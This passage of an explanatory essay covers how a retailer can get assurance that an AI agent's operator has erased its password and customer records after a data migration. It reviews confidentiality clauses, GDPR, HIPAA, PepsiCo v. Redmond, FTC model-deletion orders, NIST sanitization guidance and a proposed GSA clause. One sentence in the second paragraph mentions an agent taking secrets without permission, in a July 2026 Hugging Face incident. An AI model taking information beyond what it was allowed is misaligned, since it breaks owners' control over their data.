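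An agent that never sees the password can still see the data, but the service can sometimes hide that too. To check that the customer records had arrived intact, the service could compute a hash of each record on both servers and tell the agent whether every pair matched, which is one bit of information. If some didn't match, the service could give the agent the numbers of those records. The agent would still need to read any garbled address it had to repair, though perhaps for only a few customers.

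These protections must all be in place before the agent learns the secret. If the retailer had the operator move the agent into a TEE on Wednesday, anything the agent had written down on Monday and Tuesday could still exist outside it. The retailer could rotate the password and give the new one only to the service, but it couldn't do the same for records the agent had already read. Attestation also doesn't protect secrets that an agent takes without permission, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, because the owner has no chance to check the program first.

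## Legal duties when information cannot be returned

A retailer that didn't arrange any protection before the agent saw its secrets can still fall back on the law, which has long dealt with a similar problem when employees change jobs. Employees can't be made to forget what they know, so courts and contracts forbid them to use or disclose the information and make them liable if they do. The retailer can get the same kind of assurance from the operator. This would give it a claim if the operator misused its customer records, but wouldn't prove that the records were gone.

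### Return-or-destroy clauses

A confidentiality agreement usually requires the recipient to return or destroy the information when the work ends, and often to sign a certificate confirming this. Contracts for handling personal data contain similar terms. Openli's *Data retention & deletion* (2024) quotes a clause under which a supplier must delete all the personal data and certify this to its client, unless the law requires the supplier to keep it.

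The agent can't usefully sign a certificate of deletion, because it isn't a legal person and nobody can sue it. An officer of the operator has to sign instead, and will probably rely on what the engineers report. If the operator's memory software keeps the text of deleted memories, as mem0 did, the officer may sign a false certificate in good faith.

The clause should therefore list the places to clear. Law Insider's *Obligations of Business Associate Upon Termination*, a sample clause for health data, requires a company to recover the data from its subcontractors and agents (people or firms that act for it) before returning or destroying it. For the migration, the list would include the AI agent's stored memory, the operator's logs and backups, any adapter trained on the job, and the hosting account.

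A certificate also makes it easier for the retailer to sue later. The retailer only has to show that the operator still had a copy after certifying that it had destroyed them all, whereas without a certificate it might have to show that the operator misused the records.

Liability deters a dishonest operator only if the expected cost of keeping a copy exceeds the gain:

chance of being caught × damages > value of the copy

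If the records are worth $20,000 to the operator and the operator has a 5% chance of being caught, the damages must exceed $400,000 to deter it. Suppliers often cap their liability, sometimes at the fees for the job, and a cap that low would remove most of the deterrent on a small migration.

### Whether an agent has an "unaided memory"

Some confidentiality agreements contain a residuals clause, which lets the recipient's staff use whatever remains in their unaided memory, usually provided they didn't memorise it on purpose. A consultant who has seen a retailer's database design could use what she remembers of it for her next client, but couldn't consult her notes. The exception exists because a company can't control what its employees remember, and would otherwise have to keep them off all similar work.

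An agent that looks something up in its stored memory is consulting its notes. The reason for the unaided-memory exception doesn't apply to a model's weights, although recalling something from them is closer to unaided memory because the model doesn't have to open a file. Information from the job gets into the weights only through training, which looks much like memorising on purpose. A model can also reproduce a nine-digit number exactly, and the operator can run copies of it for thousands of clients.

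An operator could still argue that whatever its model has learned is residual knowledge, so the retailer should strike out the clause or limit it to human beings.

### Personal data in Europe and health records in the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would treat the retailer as the "controller" of its customers' data and the operator as the "processor". Under Article 28(3)(g) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the processor must delete or return all the personal data when the service ends, whichever the controller chooses. If it returns the data, it must still delete its existing copies.

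The next item in the same article requires the operator to give the retailer all the information needed to demonstrate compliance, not just a certificate, and to allow audits and inspections. The UK has kept this item in its version, *Controller and processor*.

These duties cover only personal data. They don't protect the design of the retailer's database, and they probably don't apply to the agent's note to "use Lisbon hosting for this client", because the note doesn't identify a customer. So the operator could comply with Article 28 and still fail the leave-no-trace standard.

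The US health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, cover cases where deletion isn't feasible. If an agent's operator handled patient information on behalf of a clinic, it would be the clinic's "business associate". When the contract ends, a business associate must, if feasible, return or destroy all the patient information it still has in any form, and keep no copies. If that isn't feasible, it must keep protecting the information as the contract requires, and may use it only for the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces this provision, 45 CFR 164.504(e)(2)(ii)(J). *Do the HIPAA Rules require a CSP to maintain ePHI*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), applies the same rule to cloud companies.

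The fallback works well for a backup that mixes many clients' files, since the operator can keep it locked until it expires, but it works badly for model weights. If the operator can't remove the patients' records without destroying a model it sells, it might argue that running the model is the purpose that makes destruction infeasible, so it may continue. The clinic would reply that destroying the model is feasible but expensive. The provision doesn't specify how expensive destruction must be to count as infeasible.

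Contracts differ on who decides whether data can be returned or destroyed. In Law Insider's *Conduct Upon Termination*, another sample clause, both sides agree in advance that return or destruction isn't feasible. The sample that covers subcontractors requires the business associate to give its reasons in writing, and lets the client disagree. A clinic that hires an agent should insist on the second version, because under the first it rules out return or destruction before anyone knows where the agent will put the data.

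### PepsiCo v. Redmond

American courts have sometimes gone further and kept a person out of a job because of what they know. In the best-known case, William Redmond, PepsiCo's general manager for California, accepted a job at Quaker in November 1994. Quaker's Gatorade competed with PepsiCo's All Sport. Redmond had signed a confidentiality agreement but not a non-compete agreement (Seyfarth, *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled*, 2005).

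According to the judgment, available in the online collection of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, Redmond had seen PepsiCo's three-year strategy and its operating plan for 1995. He also knew how it set prices and in which markets it planned to spend extra money against rivals. PepsiCo argued that Redmond couldn't help relying on this knowledge when he made decisions about Gatorade. It didn't claim that Quaker had stolen a formula or a list of distributors. Redmond replied that he had promised Quaker not to disclose other companies' secrets and would consult its lawyers if a conflict arose.

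The trial court barred Redmond from the job at Quaker through May 1995 and from ever using or disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. It found that he would inevitably use them unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". It also found that he had lied about his plans. On the day he accepted Quaker's offer, for example, he told PepsiCo that he hadn't yet accepted it. The court was unwilling to depend on his word, which it called the "only practical verification" that he wasn't using the secrets. The appeals court thought his evasions might have been a negotiating tactic, but it deferred to the trial judge and upheld the order.

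This reasoning became known as the inevitable disclosure doctrine. The main objection, raised in FindLaw's *Ways to Keep Trade Secret Litigation From Becoming Inevitable*, is that courts have granted such orders without any showing that someone had taken or disclosed a secret. Redmond lost more than five months in his new job because of what he knew and what he might do with it, and PepsiCo got much of the benefit of a non-compete agreement he had never signed.

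One point in PepsiCo's favour is that nobody could have detected any misuse of its plans. If Gatorade had cut its prices in the right city at the right time, PepsiCo couldn't have shown why. The order was also temporary, and the court distinguished PepsiCo's particular plans from the general skills that Redmond was free to take with him. Earlier decisions had held that moving to a similar job at a competitor isn't enough by itself to justify an order. Even so, the doctrine is hard on an honest employee, who can't prove that they will keep a secret. Courts have used it less than many people expected in 1995, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Posts tagged PepsiCo Inc. v. Redmond*.

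### Keeping an agent away from a competitor

An agent can have the ability that the court thought uncanny: it can work for the retailer's closest competitor without relying on anything of the retailer's. This is true if the operator starts the next job with an empty context and an empty store, and hasn't trained the model on the migration. An order barring the model from the competitor's work would then protect nothing, and it could be very disruptive because one model may serve most of the shops in a market at once.

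An agent that carries its notes from client to client is more like Redmond, and so is a model trained on the transcripts. The inevitable disclosure doctrine is easier to defend here than it was against him, because the agent has no livelihood to lose. A court could bar the operator from using those notes, or an adapter trained on those transcripts, for a client's competitor without restricting the rest of the operator's business.

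It isn't clear that courts will extend the doctrine to software, so the retailer would do better to put the restriction in the contract. For example, the operator could agree that for a year it won't use any stored memory or weights exposed to the retailer's data to serve a named competitor. The retailer would still have to check compliance from the operator's logs, which may be incomplete or false. A time limit also works better for secrets that soon lose their value, such as a plan for next year's prices, than for lasting ones, such as a customer's date of birth.

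### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models built on wrongly obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), by the law firm Mintz, traces it to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica over data from Facebook users. By the end of 2023, the FTC had also used it in settlements with Everalbum, Edmodo, Rite Aid, and WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo.

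Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and developed face recognition technology. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, required it to delete three things:

| What Everalbum had to delete | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings (numbers describing a face) made from users' photos without their express consent | 90 days |
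| Any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users | 90 days |

The order required the company to delete the whole model, however little the data contributed to it, so nobody has to test whether the model has unlearned something. But the company could still have kept a copy. For each deletion, it had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records, interview employees who agreed, and pose as a customer. The order lasts at least 20 years.

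The FTC agreed to publish Everalbum's compliance report after a request described in World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021). The company later renamed itself Paravision, and its chief executive signed the report under penalty of perjury on 5 May 2022. The report covers the deletions in one sentence, which says only that the company had submitted its written statements on time. It also states that the company didn't train the technology it sells on data from the app. It describes no technical test, but attaches about 30 signed forms in which employees acknowledge receiving the order.

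The report is evidence that a named executive was willing to risk prosecution by saying that FTC orders had led to the destruction of algorithms. His statement is worth more than an unsigned assurance because he had something to lose, but it is still only his word. Mintz goes too far in treating the report as a demonstration that the destruction happened.

The FTC may now be less willing to order companies to delete data and algorithms. Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that FTC commissioner Mark Meador called such deletions "the more extreme measures". On the day he spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that didn't require anyone to delete anything, although OkCupid had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014.

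According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the OkCupid user data, which included 3 million photos. It later told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data. It didn't answer when Reuters asked how many models there had been and how long they had been in use. Even if everything Clarifai said is true, it had the photos for about 12 years, and deleting a model doesn't reverse the decisions people made with it.

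### What a certificate for a wiped disk records

Official guidance on wiping storage media gives a more detailed model for a certificate. The current version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, SP 800-88 Revision 2 (September 2025), defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so sanitization doesn't guarantee that recovery is impossible. For most techniques, it refers readers to outside standards, such as IEEE 2883, but it expands the earlier advice on erasing data by destroying encryption keys.

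The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) distinguishes verification, which establishes whether the wiping technique finished properly, from validation, which establishes whether it removed the data. A tool can overwrite everything it can reach on a drive and report success, but leave data in spare areas it can't reach. Under the draft, sampling the drive's contents afterwards is necessary only if the organisation requires it.

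The certificate should record:

- the device's manufacturer, model, serial number and type, and where it came from
- the method and technique, and the tool and its version
- how somebody verified the result
- the name, position, contact details and signature of whoever did the checks, with the date and place

BitRaser's *What is a Certificate of Destruction?*, from a company that sells erasure software, lists nearly the same fields for the final version.

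A certificate like this would suit a disk that the operator is about to throw away. It would help little with the migration, because it identifies one device and the retailer is asking about a password that may be on many. The form has no field for an agent's summary or an account with another company. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that the organisation already knows where its information is, and warn that an organisation that doesn't know will probably lose control of some of it. They add that, without good tracking, the records show only that somebody wiped particular media, not that the organisation is wiping all of them.

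### A proposed clause for US government contracts

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, proposed a contract clause written specifically for language models. It issued a revised version on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The clause would apply to contracts under which a language model processes government data. It would exempt models built into common commercial products such as word processors, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*.

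According to the same summary, contractors would have to permanently delete all government data and "custom developments" when the contract ends, and certify the deletion. *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, by the law firm Ward & Berry, reports that the March draft also required certified deletion. If "custom developments" includes adapters, a contractor would have to delete an adapter trained for an agency as well as the agency's files.

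The June version also prohibits contractors from using government data to train models, according to PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracting. This ban is probably more useful than the duty to delete, because data that never enters a model's weights doesn't have to be removed from them. An auditor would still need the training records to check that the contractor had complied.

*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) adds that the requirements would bind the whole supply chain, including developers and service providers that have no contract with the government. The retailer should ask for the same if its operator rents a model from another company. Otherwise, the operator could delete everything it controls and sign an accurate certificate about its own systems while the model company kept a log containing the password.
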